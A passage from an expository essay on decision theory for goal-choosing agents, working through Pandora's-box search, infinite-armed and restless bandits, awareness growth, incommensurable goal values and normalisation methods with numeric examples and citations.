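If $p$ is 1/10,000, then $r$ is 800 and searching beats every goal the agent has. If $p$ is 1/100,000, a new goal is worth 0.01 on average, which is less than the search cost of 0.02. The equation then gives $r = 0.01 - 0.02 = -0.01$, so the agent shouldn't search even if it has no goals.

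The agent will struggle to tell which case it is in. A thousand searches would find nothing 90% of the time in the richer case and 99% of the time in the poorer one. If the agent initially thought the two cases equally likely, a thousand failures would lower its probability for the richer case only from 50% to 48%. If the best goal it knows is worth 1, it should keep searching until it has failed about 23,000 times in a row. By then it would have used computation worth about 460 times as much as that goal.

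An agent that wrongly assumes the poorer case gives up an expected 800. One that wrongly assumes the richer case, and never revises that assumption, uses up 2,000 on average to find a goal worth 1,000.

*Pandora with Inaccurate Priors* (Banihashem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this, but its proof assumes that all values lie between 0 and 1. The error in a searcher's beliefs about a box is defined as the largest gap, over all amounts, between the true and believed probabilities that the box's value is at most that amount. If this error is at most $\epsilon$ for each of $n$ boxes, a searcher who relies on these beliefs loses at most a constant times $n\epsilon$. In the example, $\epsilon$ is only 0.00009. But if values can reach 1,000, the bound is 1,000 times as large, and with an endless supply of possible goals, $n$ has no limit either.

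The example has only two outcomes, but smoother distributions can be just as sensitive. Suppose the least valuable new goal is worth 1, and the probability that a goal is worth more than $x$ is $x^{-a}$. The smaller the exponent $a$, the heavier the tail, which means that very valuable goals are less rare. For $a$ greater than 1, the equation for the reservation value becomes

$$\frac{r^{1-a}}{a-1} = c.$$

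The table gives the results for a search cost of 0.02.

| Exponent $a$ | Median value of a new goal | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.26 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 1.59 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 2 | infinite |

The typical goal is worth about the same in every row, but the reservation value rises from 5 to infinity. When $a$ is 1, the expected value of a new goal is infinite, and so is the expected gain from searching again, whatever the agent has found so far. The agent should therefore turn down even a goal worth a million to look for another, so it never starts work on anything. Greminger avoids such cases by assuming that values have a finite mean and variance, which excludes every row except the first.

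A designer could instead cap how much any goal can count for. With $a = 1$ and a cap of $M$, the expected gain from another search is $\ln(M/r)$, so $r$ is about 98% of $M$. The agent will accept a goal worth 98 if the cap is 100, but needs one worth 980,000 if the cap is a million. The cap ensures that the search ends, but it also almost entirely determines when the search ends.

### Bandits with infinitely many arms

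Weitzman's searcher learns what a box contains by opening it once, but an agent usually has to work on a goal for a while to learn how good it is. That takes time it could have spent looking for other goals. Researchers study this trade-off as the infinitely-many-armed bandit problem. At each step, the agent either tries an arm it has already seen or draws a new one from an infinite pool, called a reservoir.

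Carpentier and Valko (2015), in *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits*, study an agent that has $n$ trials and must then choose one arm from an infinite pool. They measure how far that arm's average reward falls short of the best possible average in the pool. Their guarantees assume that rewards are bounded, so that a best possible average exists, and that the proportion of arms within $\epsilon$ of it is roughly $\epsilon^\beta$ when $\epsilon$ is small, where $\beta$ describes how rare near-best arms are. If average rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, $\beta$ is 1, and about one arm in 10 is within 0.1 of the best. If $\beta$ is 5, the proportion is about one in 100,000.

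Apart from logarithmic factors, the shortfall shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ when $\beta$ is less than 2 and like $n^{-1/\beta}$ when it is greater. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many trials when $\beta$ is 1 and 32 times as many when it is 5. Carpentier and Valko prove that no method can do much better, and that an agent that doesn't know $\beta$ can estimate it well enough from its own draws. The agent's assumption that the tail has this form must still be correct. If there is no limit on how good an arm can be, as in the table, there is no best arm to measure a shortfall from.

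*Pure-Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits with General Arm Reservoirs* (Aziz, Jamieson and Aslam, 2018) makes no assumption about the shape of the pool. Its method draws many arms, tries each once, discards the worse half, and then doubles the trials per survivor in each later round. The paper tests the method on votes for 3,795 entries in a *New Yorker* cartoon caption contest. Methods that considered only a small random sample of captions quickly found a fairly funny one but missed the best. The new method could start with many more captions because it discarded some early.

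The agent can use the method without knowing the pool, but the number of draws it needs depends on how common the near-best arms are. If it doesn't know how common they are, it can't tell whether it has drawn enough. Aziz and colleagues note that researchers consider pools with just two kinds of arm especially difficult, because the agent has either found a good arm or it hasn't, and cannot improve gradually. The goals worth 1,000 or nothing form a pool of this kind.

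One way around the problem is to aim for a goal in the top 1% of the pool instead of the best one. With 299 random draws, an agent has a 95% chance of including at least one such goal, however value is distributed in the pool. But a high rank doesn't guarantee a high value. If one goal in 10,000 is worth 1,000 and the rest are worth nothing, 99% of the goals in the top 1% are worth nothing.

These results concern choosing a single arm at the end. An agent that pursues goals throughout its life also cares about the reward it collects along the way. As of 2018, Aziz and colleagues knew of no method with near-optimal guarantees on that reward for an arbitrary unknown pool.

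The pool may also contain both good and inferior arms, with the good ones becoming rarer over time or as the agent draws from it. For this case, Kalvit and Zeevi (2021) prove in *Bandits with Dynamic Arm-acquisition Costs* that if the probabilities of drawing a good arm have a finite sum, every policy's expected loss relative to always using a good arm grows in proportion to time.

For example, suppose the first draw is good with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/9, the third with probability 1/16, and so on. An agent that searches forever then has probability 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × ⋯ = 1/2 of never finding a good arm. If the probabilities instead fall as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum is infinite, and the agent is certain to find a good arm eventually. Kalvit and Zeevi show that this boundary is nearly exact, because good policies exist if the probability falls only slightly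 more slowly than in the second case.

If an agent thinks of its easiest and most rewarding goals first, the goals left to find get worse as it goes. The agent can't tell from the early ones alone which side of the boundary it will end up on.

### Becoming aware of new possibilities

So far the agent has had a probability distribution over the goals it might find, but it's not clear how it can assign probabilities to goals it has never thought of. Ordinary Bayesian learning starts from a list of possibilities and shifts probability among them as evidence comes in. When the agent thinks of a new goal, the list gets longer, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much probability the new goal should get.

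In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this situation, which they call reverse Bayesianism. When an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it should lower the probabilities of the old ones without changing their relative sizes. If it gave two possibilities 60% and 40%, and then gives a new third one 20%, the first two should fall to 48% and 32%.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that rationality doesn't require this in general, because a new thought can bear on the old possibilities. Suppose a historian thinks a lost letter is equally likely to be in a library or a museum. It then occurs to her that someone may have filed it with a collection of maps, and she knows that only the library keeps maps. She now has a reason to think the library more likely, though she has found no new documents and both places were on her list from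 the start. Goals can affect one another in the same way, since an agent that thinks of a new use for a skill has a reason to revalue its older goals that involve the skill.

Both rules apply after the agent has thought of the new possibility, but an agent deciding whether to search needs a value beforehand. One proposal is to add a catch-all to the list for everything the agent hasn't conceived of. In later work, Karni and Vierø model an agent that expects to discover outcomes it can't yet imagine. They show that if the agent's choices satisfy certain axioms, those choices reveal how likely it considers such a discovery and how good or bad it expects the outcome to be.

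Karni and Vierø recover the value of the catch-all from preferences the agent already has, but an agent deciding whether to use computation on a search needs that value first, in order to form the preference. The axioms don't determine the value, since two agents could satisfy all of them while one values the unknown at 0.1 and the other at 1,000.

Steele and Stefánsson's objection is also a problem for the catch-all. If thinking of a new possibility can change the relative probabilities of the old ones, the agent can't just move some probability out of the catch-all and leave its other beliefs alone. It may have to revalue its existing goals each time it thinks of a new one, which separate scoring was supposed to avoid.

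### How often the next goal will be new

Part of the catch-all's value can be estimated from data. In 1953, I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. If an agent has come up with 200 goals, and 30 of them are of kinds that have occurred only once, the probability that the next goal will be of a new kind is about 30/200, or 15%.

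This works because each of the 200 goals can be treated as if the agent had already seen the other 199. The goal would then have been new to the agent if its kind appears only once among the 200. This is true of 30 goals, so a goal picked at random would have been new 15% of the time. The estimate requires independent draws from a stable pool and a way to decide which goals are of the same kind, but no list of the kinds the agent hasn't seen.

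The estimate uses only counts, so it doesn't measure what a new goal will be worth. The chance of finding a new kind adds at most 0.15 to the expected value of a search if no goal can be worth more than 1, but it could add as much as 150 if goals can be worth up to 1,000. The 200 goals don't show which limit is right, because a kind that turns up once in 10,000 draws would be missing from 98% of samples of 200.

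### Learning the pool from samples

One reply is that the agent doesn't need to know the pool in advance, because it can learn about a stable pool by drawing from it. This works if values have a known limit. Suppose new goals are worth anything from 0 to 1, and an agent that doesn't know how the values are spread looks at 200 of them. It can estimate the reservation value by finding the $r$ at which the average excess in its sample equals 0.02. If the true value is 0.8, the estimate will usually fall between about 0.77 and 0.83. Each search uses up 0.02 in value, so the sample uses up 4, which is more than any one goal is worth. The sample is still well worth taking for an agent that will draw on the same pool for thousands of blocks of computing time.

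*Generalizing Complex Hypotheses on Product Distributions* (2019) gives general guarantees for this approach when searchers have only samples from each box and values and costs are at most 1. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of samples sufficient to come within $\epsilon$ of the best expected result grows as $n/\epsilon^2$ for $n$ boxes. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore takes about four times as many samples.

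*Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that reservation values remain optimal for a large class of learning rules when an agent also learns as it searches. Learning is harder to handle when discovering an option and inspecting it are separate steps. Greminger explains that a consumer may discover many phones that look promising and then find on inspection that none of them suits him. His best option is no better than before, but he now expects more from future discoveries, so searching has become more attractive. The discovery value then depends on a long chain of possible later searches and takes a lot of computation to calculate. Greminger gives two bounds that are easier to compute: a lower bound from looking only a few discoveries ahead, and an upper bound from assuming that the next discovery will settle all uncertainty about the pool.

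Samples help much less if the tail is heavy, because the goals that matter most for the estimate are the least likely to be sampled. The pool in the table with an exponent of 2 has a reservation value of 50. Even if the agent knows the form of the distribution and has to estimate only the exponent, a sample of 200 goals leaves a standard error of about 0.14. Exponents within two standard errors of 2 give reservation values from about 17 to about 370.

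The first assumption behind dividing computation, that the agent knows its goals in advance, is therefore stronger than necessary. The agent doesn't need a list of future goals if it draws them from a stable pool, has a valid limit on their value, and draws often enough to learn the pool's distribution. A program that generates goals by a fixed procedure could meet these conditions if it can also determine what the goals are worth with little computation.

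A searcher can also handle some changes in the pool. *Contextual Pandora's Box* (Atsidakou, Caramanis and colleagues, 2022) allows the distribution of values to change in every round, as long as the searcher can see features of each option that predict its reservation value. The paper's algorithm learns how the features relate to reservation values and performs comparably to a searcher who knows every distribution. An agent could use this method if, for example, the field in which it looks for a goal reliably predicts what it will find there.

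But the connection between features and values has to hold for goals unlike any the agent has seen, and the goals an open-ended agent can think of change as it learns. A student who has just learned calculus can set herself problems she couldn't have stated a year earlier, so no sample of her earlier goals would have included them.

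## What if the goals' values have no common scale?

To decide which goal should get an hour, an agent needs to know the exchange rate between goals, or how much progress on one is worth in terms of the other. When the gains on goals A and B were in the same units, an agent with four hours did best by spending two on each. If we measure B's gains in units a third the size, its hours yield 18, 9, 4.5 and 2.25 instead of 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75. An agent that adds up the numbers will then spend one hour on A and three on B, though nothing about either goal has changed.

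The agent doesn't need an exact rate. With B back in its original units, the best split depends on the rate as follows.

| Worth of one unit of B, in units of A | Hours on A | Hours on B |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/6 | 4 | 0 |
| 1/6 to 2/3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2/3 to 8/3 | 2 | 2 |
| 8/3 to 32/3 | 1 | 3 |
| above 32/3 | 0 | 4 |

The even split stays best while the rate varies by a factor of four. But an agent that knows only that a unit of A is worth more than a unit of B can't choose among the first three rows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that some authors call values incommensurable when one is better but nobody can measure by how much. Others reserve the word for options that can't be ranked at all, which is the sense used from here on.

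### An unknown rate

If there is a correct rate but the agent is unsure of it, the agent can treat the rate like any other uncertain quantity. Suppose it knows what a unit of A is worth, and thinks a unit of B is equally likely to be worth one or three units of A. The average is 2, so it splits its hours evenly. That split is best if the true rate is 1, but if the true rate is 3, the agent gains 39 when it could have gained 39.5. Learning the rate first would therefore be worth 0.25 on average, while an hour spent learning it would take the place of an hour of work that gains 4, so the agent should work without learning the rate.

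Averaging goes wrong if the agent has no fixed unit to average in. Suppose a unit of B is equally likely to be worth 8 units of A or an eighth of one. The average is about 4.06, so B gets three hours. Equivalently, a unit of A is equally likely to be worth an eighth of a unit of B or 8 units. That average is also about 4.06, so A gets three hours. The results conflict because the first calculation holds the value of A fixed and the second holds the value of B fixed. To choose between them, the agent needs a third standard that measures both goals.

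The agent also cannot infer the rate from past choices. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, considers someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday. This person may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard and deliberated until a preference formed. The record of the choice is the same in each case. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises a similar problem with the data that developers use to align AI systems with human values. The people who supply this data must always prefer one of two alternatives and cannot mark them as incomparable. Anyone who fits a rate to such data will get one, even if the people who made the choices had none.

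### Neither better, worse nor equal

An example in Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) suggests that a rate could be missing, and not just hard to find. A person tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but it might still not taste better than the coffee. If the coffee and the first tea had been equally good, the more fragrant tea would have to taste better than the coffee, so the first two drinks were not equally good. The drinker is unlikely to be simply ignorant of which is better, since she is the authority on how the drinks taste to her.

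Some philosophers conclude that in most hard cases one option really is better, or the two are equal, and we just can't tell. Others conclude that the options are incomparable, or that "better" is too vague to settle the matter. Chang proposes a fourth relation, parity, in which two options are comparable although neither is better and they are not equal. She assumes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they are not equally creative. She then imagines a series of sculptors running from Michelangelo down to a very bad one, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. Mozart is plainly more creative than the last sculptor. If such a small change can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, then Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

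Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that Chang's argument looks like the ancient paradox in which taking away one grain never stops a heap from being a heap. If the argument's predicate is vague, the argument probably commits the same fallacy. If the predicate is precise, Elson thinks the argument either assumes its conclusion or fails to persuade anyone who doubted that conclusion.

An agent dividing its time doesn't need to settle this dispute, because parity and incomparability both prevent it from giving each option a single number. *Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of someone who has no preference between mushroom and anchovy pizza, and none between anchovy and pepperoni, but prefers pepperoni to mushroom. If "no preference" meant equal value, all three would be equal, and the person would not prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

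Goals that differ in kind don't always cause this trouble. Wang stresses that incommensurability holds between options, not between objectives, so a shopper can have definite preferences among baskets of apples and oranges. Following the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, Wang counts two options as incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. Wang suggests that an AI agent could detect such cases by using several scoring functions with slightly different weights and treating a choice as settled only when all of them agree.

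Suppose that every rate from 1 to 4 between A and B is permissible. At all these rates, an even split is better than giving A three or four hours, and giving A one hour is better than giving it none. Whether A should get one hour or two depends on the rate. Raising the gain from A's second hour from 4 to 4.1 doesn't change that, so the choice resembles the one between coffee and tea. The agent can rule out three of the five splits and pick either of the others. If the permissible rates had all fallen between 2/3 and 8/3, the same split would have been best at every rate.

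With many goals, the permissible weightings may give an agent no basis for choosing which goals to serve. Suppose there are 20 goals, each of which gains one unit of its own kind of value from its first hour and nothing after that, and the permissible weight of each unit ranges independently from 1 to 2. An agent with four hours can serve four goals. Any four are the best choice if they each have a weight of 2 and the rest have a weight of 1. The value of computation therefore can't rule out any of the 4,845 ways to choose four goals, though the agent can still pick one at random. A 21st goal adds 1,140 more.

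Uncertainty about results can help an agent choose between computations even when it can't compare the results themselves. Suppose one computation will advance A if a coin lands heads and B if it lands tails, while another will do the reverse, and the first also brings a small bonus. However the coin lands, the agent may have no preference between the two results, because the bonus is too small to make either one better. Yet the first computation offers the same chances of advancing A and B as the second, plus the bonus. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that in cases of this kind a rational agent has to prefer the option with the bonus.

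### Putting goals on one scale

An agent without an exchange rate could construct one, most simply by scaling each goal so that its total attainable gain is 1. If work on either goal yields nothing more after the fourth hour, the totals are 15 for A and 11.25 for B. On the new scale, the four hours of work on either goal are worth 0.53, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.07 successively, so the agent splits its time evenly.

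Then the agent discovers that working on B for much longer than the four hours it has would bring B's total to 45. B's early hours still gain as much as before, but on the new scale the first is worth only 0.13 and the second 0.07. The agent now gives A three hours and B one, so B loses an hour because its possible total is higher than the agent had thought. If B's total had no upper limit, its hours would be worth zero on this scale.

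In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reject this method for a different reason. They mainly study how to act when unsure which moral theory is true, a problem with the same structure. They tentatively suggest that their solution might also help to weigh incommensurable goods such as human welfare and the environment. They imagine a woman who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the other 1% to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. If both theories get the same range, a lie is as bad on one theory as ten billion lives of agony on the other. She must therefore tell the truth to a murderer at her door, even though a lie would save her family. An all-or-nothing goal would likewise take up too much of an agent's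 time.

They prefer to give every theory the same variance, a measure of how widely its values spread around their average, so that theories in which a person has equal confidence have equal influence. A theory that values all options equally has no influence on the choice, so they measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest theory of that kind. With ordinary straight-line distance and a fixed list of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Other definitions of distance lead to other methods, such as giving every theory the same range. They also support equal variances with a second argument, based on the study of voting power. It requires that a tiny increase in confidence in any theory should improve the resulting decisions by the same expected amount, measured by that theory's values, and only equal variances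 meet this requirement.

The variance depends on which options the agent counts. Over the five possible splits of four hours, A has a standard deviation of 5.5 and B of 4.1, so one unit of B is worth 4/3 units of A and the even split is best. Adding a reckless shortcut that achieves nothing on A and scores −30 on B raises the standard deviations to 6.2 and 14.4. One unit of B is then worth 0.43 units of A, and the best split gives A three hours, even though no sensible agent would take the shortcut.

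Other normalisations share this defect. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, by Stuart Armstrong, notes that irrelevant options can affect any normalisation that avoids outcomes that are worse according to every utility function and does not let one utility function dictate the choice. Armstrong worked on the problem with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, and writes that in a sense the search for a principled method failed.

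MacAskill and colleagues agree that an agent shouldn't set a new scale for each decision, because it could then choose a first option over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. They would instead set one scale for all the decisions the agent might ever face, weighted by the probabilities it held before it had any evidence. If the agent used its current probabilities, the scale would shift as it learned, and it could knowingly choose an option it would later regret. Setting the scale in advance avoids this only if the scale covers every option from the start. An agent that thinks of goals it couldn't previously have described must either leave them off the scale or rescale everything when they appear.

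Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that even when the theories stay fixed, equalizing variances can also prescribe a series of choices that, according to every theory, has lower expected value than the opposite choices.

Equal influence is also a strange aim for goals, because tidying a bookshelf would count as much as curing a disease. A person can reduce the influence of an implausible moral theory by having little confidence in it. An agent's goals aren't true or false, so it would have to weight them by importance instead, and choosing those weights means choosing exchange rates between goals.

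### The Nash bargaining product

A rule from bargaining theory gets by without a common unit. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that two people who can't compare their gains should choose the agreement that maximises the product of those gains. Applied to goals, the rule is to maximise

$$\prod_i (u_i - d_i)^{w_i},$$

where $u_i$ is the value achieved on goal $i$, $d_i$ is its fallback point, meaning what it would get if there were no agreement, and $w_i$ is its weight. If A and B have equal weights and fallback points of zero, an even split gives 12 × 9 = 108. Three hours for either goal and one for the other gives 84. Tripling B's units triples all these products, so the even split still wins.

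The agent no longer needs an exchange rate, but it needs a fallback value for each goal. Suppose the agent has promised someone that B will reach at least 7, and so treats 7 as B's fallback. The even split now scores 12 × (9 − 7) = 24, while one hour on A and three on B scores 8 × (10.5 − 7) = 28. For a goal the agent has just invented, the natural fallback is zero, since the goal would make no progress if the agent spent no thought on it.

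With a fallback of zero, a goal that gets nothing makes the whole product zero. When goal C joins A and B, the agent must give it at least one of its four hours, even if C's gains were a thousandth of their size. This is because the product ignores C's units, along with any information they carry about how much C matters. If progress on each goal is proportional to time, each goal's share of the time equals its share of the total weight. Two equally weighted goals get two hours each, and forty get six minutes each. If each of the forty needs ten minutes of setup before it gains anything, every division scores zero and the rule can't rank them.

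In *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) recommends the product, along with related methods, for conflicts within a single agent. One post in the series, *Respecting your local preferences*, describes someone who is two-thirds devoted to saving the world and one-third to playing video games. This person might be in any of five kinds of world, where an hour's work does 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 units of good. If playing games counts as a single goal with a weight of 1/3, the product is highest when the person spends all their time playing in the two worlds where work does the least good, and all their time working in the other three.

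Garrabrant thinks this is a mistake, because games played in one world do nothing to satisfy the wish to play games in another. The post therefore splits that wish into five goals, one for each world, with a weight of 1/15 each. The best share of time for work then becomes 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 in the five worlds. The average share for games rises from 40% to about 46%, although the total weight of the games goals is still a third. The division of time depends on how the agent counts its goals. This effect would be even stronger for an agent that gave equal weight to every goal on its list. If it had two goals and progress was proportional to time, splitting one of them into two would raise that goal's share from a half to two-thirds.

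New options can also reverse old choices. In *Geometric rationality is not VNM rational*, Garrabrant describes a married couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and they would choose Boston because his preference is stronger. Then Bob learns that he has an 80% chance of a job in California, which would suit him far better than either city. They agree to go to California if he gets the job and otherwise to Atlanta, because Bob does so well in the first case that Alice should have her way in the second. This breaks the independence axiom of standard decision theory, which requires that mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two options never reverses the preference between them. Garrabrant accepts this for the sake of fairness. An open-ended agent that divides its time in this way can't decide how to split it between two goals without considering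 what else it might find to do.

### Do consistent choices already imply a rate?

Some writers think that an agent that trades off its goals sensibly must already have exchange rates between them, even if it is unaware of those rates. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2017) describes a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who wants only to save as many lives as possible. If no reallocation of the money would save more lives, the spending must be consistent with a single price per life, except for purchases too large to fit the budget. Similarly, if no single set of relative values could explain someone's trades among different goods, other trades would have left that person with more of one good and no less of any other.

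The same argument applies to hours of thought. Suppose an agent divides four hours between goals A and B separately on each of two days. On the first day it gives A one hour and B three, gaining 8 on A and 10.5 on B. On the second it gives A three hours and B one, gaining 14 on A and 6 on B, for totals of 22 and 16.5. Splitting the time evenly on both days would have given totals of 24 and 18. That is better on both goals, and the agent can see this without knowing what either goal is worth.

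Yudkowsky adds that the administrator need not have a particular price in mind, and that the same behaviour may fit a range of prices. For example, an agent that splits its time evenly every day is consistent with any rate from 2/3 to 8/3.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that the theorems usually cited for this conclusion don't establish it. Several assume completeness, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. But an agent might have a gap in its preferences. For example, someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar.

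The standard argument against such gaps is that an agent with them could trade the egg and the dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar short. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. If it knows what choices are coming and can plan ahead, this policy never requires it to act against its preferences. In the two-day example, an agent that gave B three hours on the first day would refuse to give A three on the second, because the totals would be worse than from two even splits. It could still choose the even split on the second day, for totals of 20 and 19.5, so it has not committed itself to a single rate.

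An agent that keeps acquiring goals doesn't know what choices are coming, a case Sami Petersen considers in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Suppose an agent gives up the egg with the dollar for the album, and only later discovers that it could swap the album for the egg alone. It must keep the album, although it has no preference between the album and the egg, so an earlier choice can force a later one. Petersen proves that, in a setting without chance events, there are always some options among which the agent may still choose arbitrarily, however many new ones turn up. In a comment on the work, John Wentworth objects that once such an agent has settled on a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen holds that the other plans were equally permissible at the start, so the agent's later behaviour doesn't show that it preferred the one it chose.

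The coherence argument doesn't determine an exchange rate for a goal the agent has never traded off against anything, because the agent's past choices are consistent with every possible rate. It does reduce the number of rates the agent has to find. A hundred goals form 4,950 pairs, but 99 rates determine all the others, and a new goal adds only one more. A single trade between the new goal and any old one narrows the new goal's rate against all the rest. An agent with incomplete preferences can leave the rate open, as long as it remembers the options it has turned down. But its first arbitrary choices about the new goal limit its later ones, and it makes them when it knows the least about the goal.

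## What if a goal's value changes while the agent works on others?

Suppose goal A is worth 10 now and loses 5 for each hour the agent delays starting it, while goal B is worth 12 at any time. Each takes an hour. An agent that starts with the more valuable goal gets 12 for B and then 5 for A, a total of 17. If it starts with A, it gets 10 and then 12, a total of 22.

The Gittins index ranks B first because it leaves out any change in a goal while the agent works on another. Here the order depends on how much each goal loses by waiting. A loses 5 and B loses nothing, so the agent should start with A. But ranking goals by that loss alone fails when the agent has only one hour in all, which it should spend on B.

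### Restless bandits

In 1988, Whittle studied projects that can change while the agent leaves them alone, which he called restless. He imagined paying the agent a subsidy for every hour it rests a project. A project's Whittle index is the subsidy at which working on it and resting it are equally good. Since resting one project frees an hour for another, the subsidy serves as the price of thought. *Threshold-indexability of restless bandits with real interval state spaces* (2026) also describes the index as a critical price, below which the agent should work on the project and above which it should let the project rest.

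Take an inbox that is worth more to clear the longer messages have piled up.

| Hours since last cleared | Gain from clearing it now | Whittle index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 or more | 12 | 12 |

The first index is 2 because a subsidy of 2 makes clearing the inbox every hour and every second hour equally good. Clearing it every hour brings 6 an hour. Clearing it every second hour brings 10 plus the subsidy of 2 over two hours, which is also 6 an hour.

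Suppose the agent's only other goal gains a steady 4 an hour, so its index is 4. An agent that always takes the larger immediate gain clears the inbox every hour and gets 6 an hour. An agent following Whittle's rule leaves the inbox after clearing it, because the inbox's index is then only 2, and returns an hour later, when that index has risen to 6. It gets 10 and 4 in alternate hours, an average of 7, which is the best possible.

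For A and B, though, the rule gives the same wrong answer as the Gittins index. If the agent received more than 10 for every hour of rest, A would never be worth doing, and if it received less, it should do A at once, so A's index is 10. B's is 12 for the same reason. The rule fails here because Whittle's subsidy is the same in every hour, while the first hour is scarcer than the second. Suppose instead that we deduct 3 for work done in the first hour and nothing for work done in the second. A then brings 7 in the first hour and 5 in the second, while B brings 9 in the first and 12 in the second, so the agent correctly does A first and then B.

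*Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) reviews methods of this kind, including one by Brown and Smith that sets a separate price for each period and is nearly optimal when there are many projects. But an agent that uses it has to set prices for future hours, and those prices depend on which goals will be competing for that time.

Whittle's index also requires indexability, which means that if resting a project is best in some state at one subsidy, it must remain best there at every higher subsidy. Some projects fail this condition, so their index isn't properly defined. Niño-Mora describes algorithms that check the condition and compute the index in time that grows with the cube of the project's number of states.

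Even with indexable projects, the rule is only a heuristic. Whittle derived it by relaxing the requirement that the agent work on exactly $m$ of its $n$ projects at each step, requiring only that it work on $m$ on average. Weber and Weiss (1990), in *On an index policy for restless bandits*, showed that as $m$ and $n$ grow in a fixed ratio, the best achievable reward per project approaches the same limit with or without this relaxation. They also found that Whittle's rule achieves this limit only under a further condition, which is roughly that the proportion of projects in each state settles to the same value wherever it starts. Their result assumes a large population of similar projects, so it gives little reason to expect the rule to perform well for an agent with a dozen unrelated goals.

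### Why exact planning is hard

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1994), in *The Complexity of Optimal Queueing Network Control*, proved that finding the best policy for restless bandits is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class includes every problem whose answers are easy to check, such as the knapsack problem, and probably many harder ones. A fast method for a PSPACE-hard problem would give a fast method for everything in the class, and most researchers believe no such method exists.

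A problem can need little memory but a lot of time. For example, if five goals have values that repeat every 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19 hours, five small counters can track them, but the same combination returns only after 323,323 hours, or about 37 years. If work doesn't affect the cycles, the agent can simply choose the best goal each hour. The problem becomes difficult when work also moves a goal to another point in its cycle, because each choice then affects the values available much later.

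The result holds even if every change is deterministic. An agent that knew exactly how each goal's value would change, whether or not it worked on that goal, could still be unable to find the best schedule in a reasonable time.

Some special cases are easier to approximate. *Approximation Algorithms for Restless Bandit Problems* (Guha and colleagues, 2007) studies monotone bandits, in which the chance that an arm changes when the agent plays it moves in only one direction as the arm rests. Solving the problem exactly is still NP-hard, but a fast algorithm can guarantee about half the best possible reward. If the chance can move both up and down, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best reward unless P = NP.

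### Three kinds of change

A goal can become more or less attractive because the world changes, the agent gets better or worse at pursuing it, or the agent comes to care about it more or less. A's decline comes from a change in the world, such as an approaching deadline or a patient's worsening condition.

The agent can handle any foreseeable change by including it in the description of the goal's state. For A, it only needs to record how many hours have passed. This also works for random changes if the agent knows their probabilities. But it makes the planning problem larger. Twenty goals with ten stages each have $10^{20}$ combinations, and tracking ten possible waiting times for each goal raises that to $10^{40}$. So the agent doesn't need to assume that values stay fixed, as long as it can forecast how they change and settles for an approximate plan.

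The agent can't do this for a change it hasn't foreseen, because it has no state to represent the change and no probability to give it. It can only notice the change afterwards and revise. Niño-Mora describes learning methods for rewards that drift or that jump at unknown times. These methods have to weight recent evidence more heavily than old, but recent evidence about a goal comes mostly from working on it, so the agent's records are unlikely to show that a neglected goal has suddenly become valuable.

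### Learning progress

Changes in competence differ from a closing deadline because the agent causes them by practising. *Manifold Bandits* (McKenzie, Hansen and Wang, 2026), which studies how to choose training problems for language models, calls this endogenous change. Ordinary bandit problems allow for it, but they don't allow practice on one goal to change the agent's competence at another, which happens all the time in learning.

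Many agents that choose their own goals estimate the value of practice by learning progress, the change in competence over a period of practice. If competence is all that matters and every goal counts equally, expected learning progress is the slope of the goal's performance profile, or how much competence the next hour of practice would add. Since the agent can't observe future progress, it uses recent progress as an estimate. An agent whose success rate has risen from 20% to 30% on one goal and from 90% to 91% on another should practise the first.

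Measuring competence on 25,000 goals takes at least 25,000 attempts, and the results go out of date as the agent learns. If the agent instead estimates its competence from practice attempts, it learns nothing about its competence on goals it hasn't practised. Designers can group goals and assume that progress on one applies to the rest of its group, but they need to know the right groups in advance.

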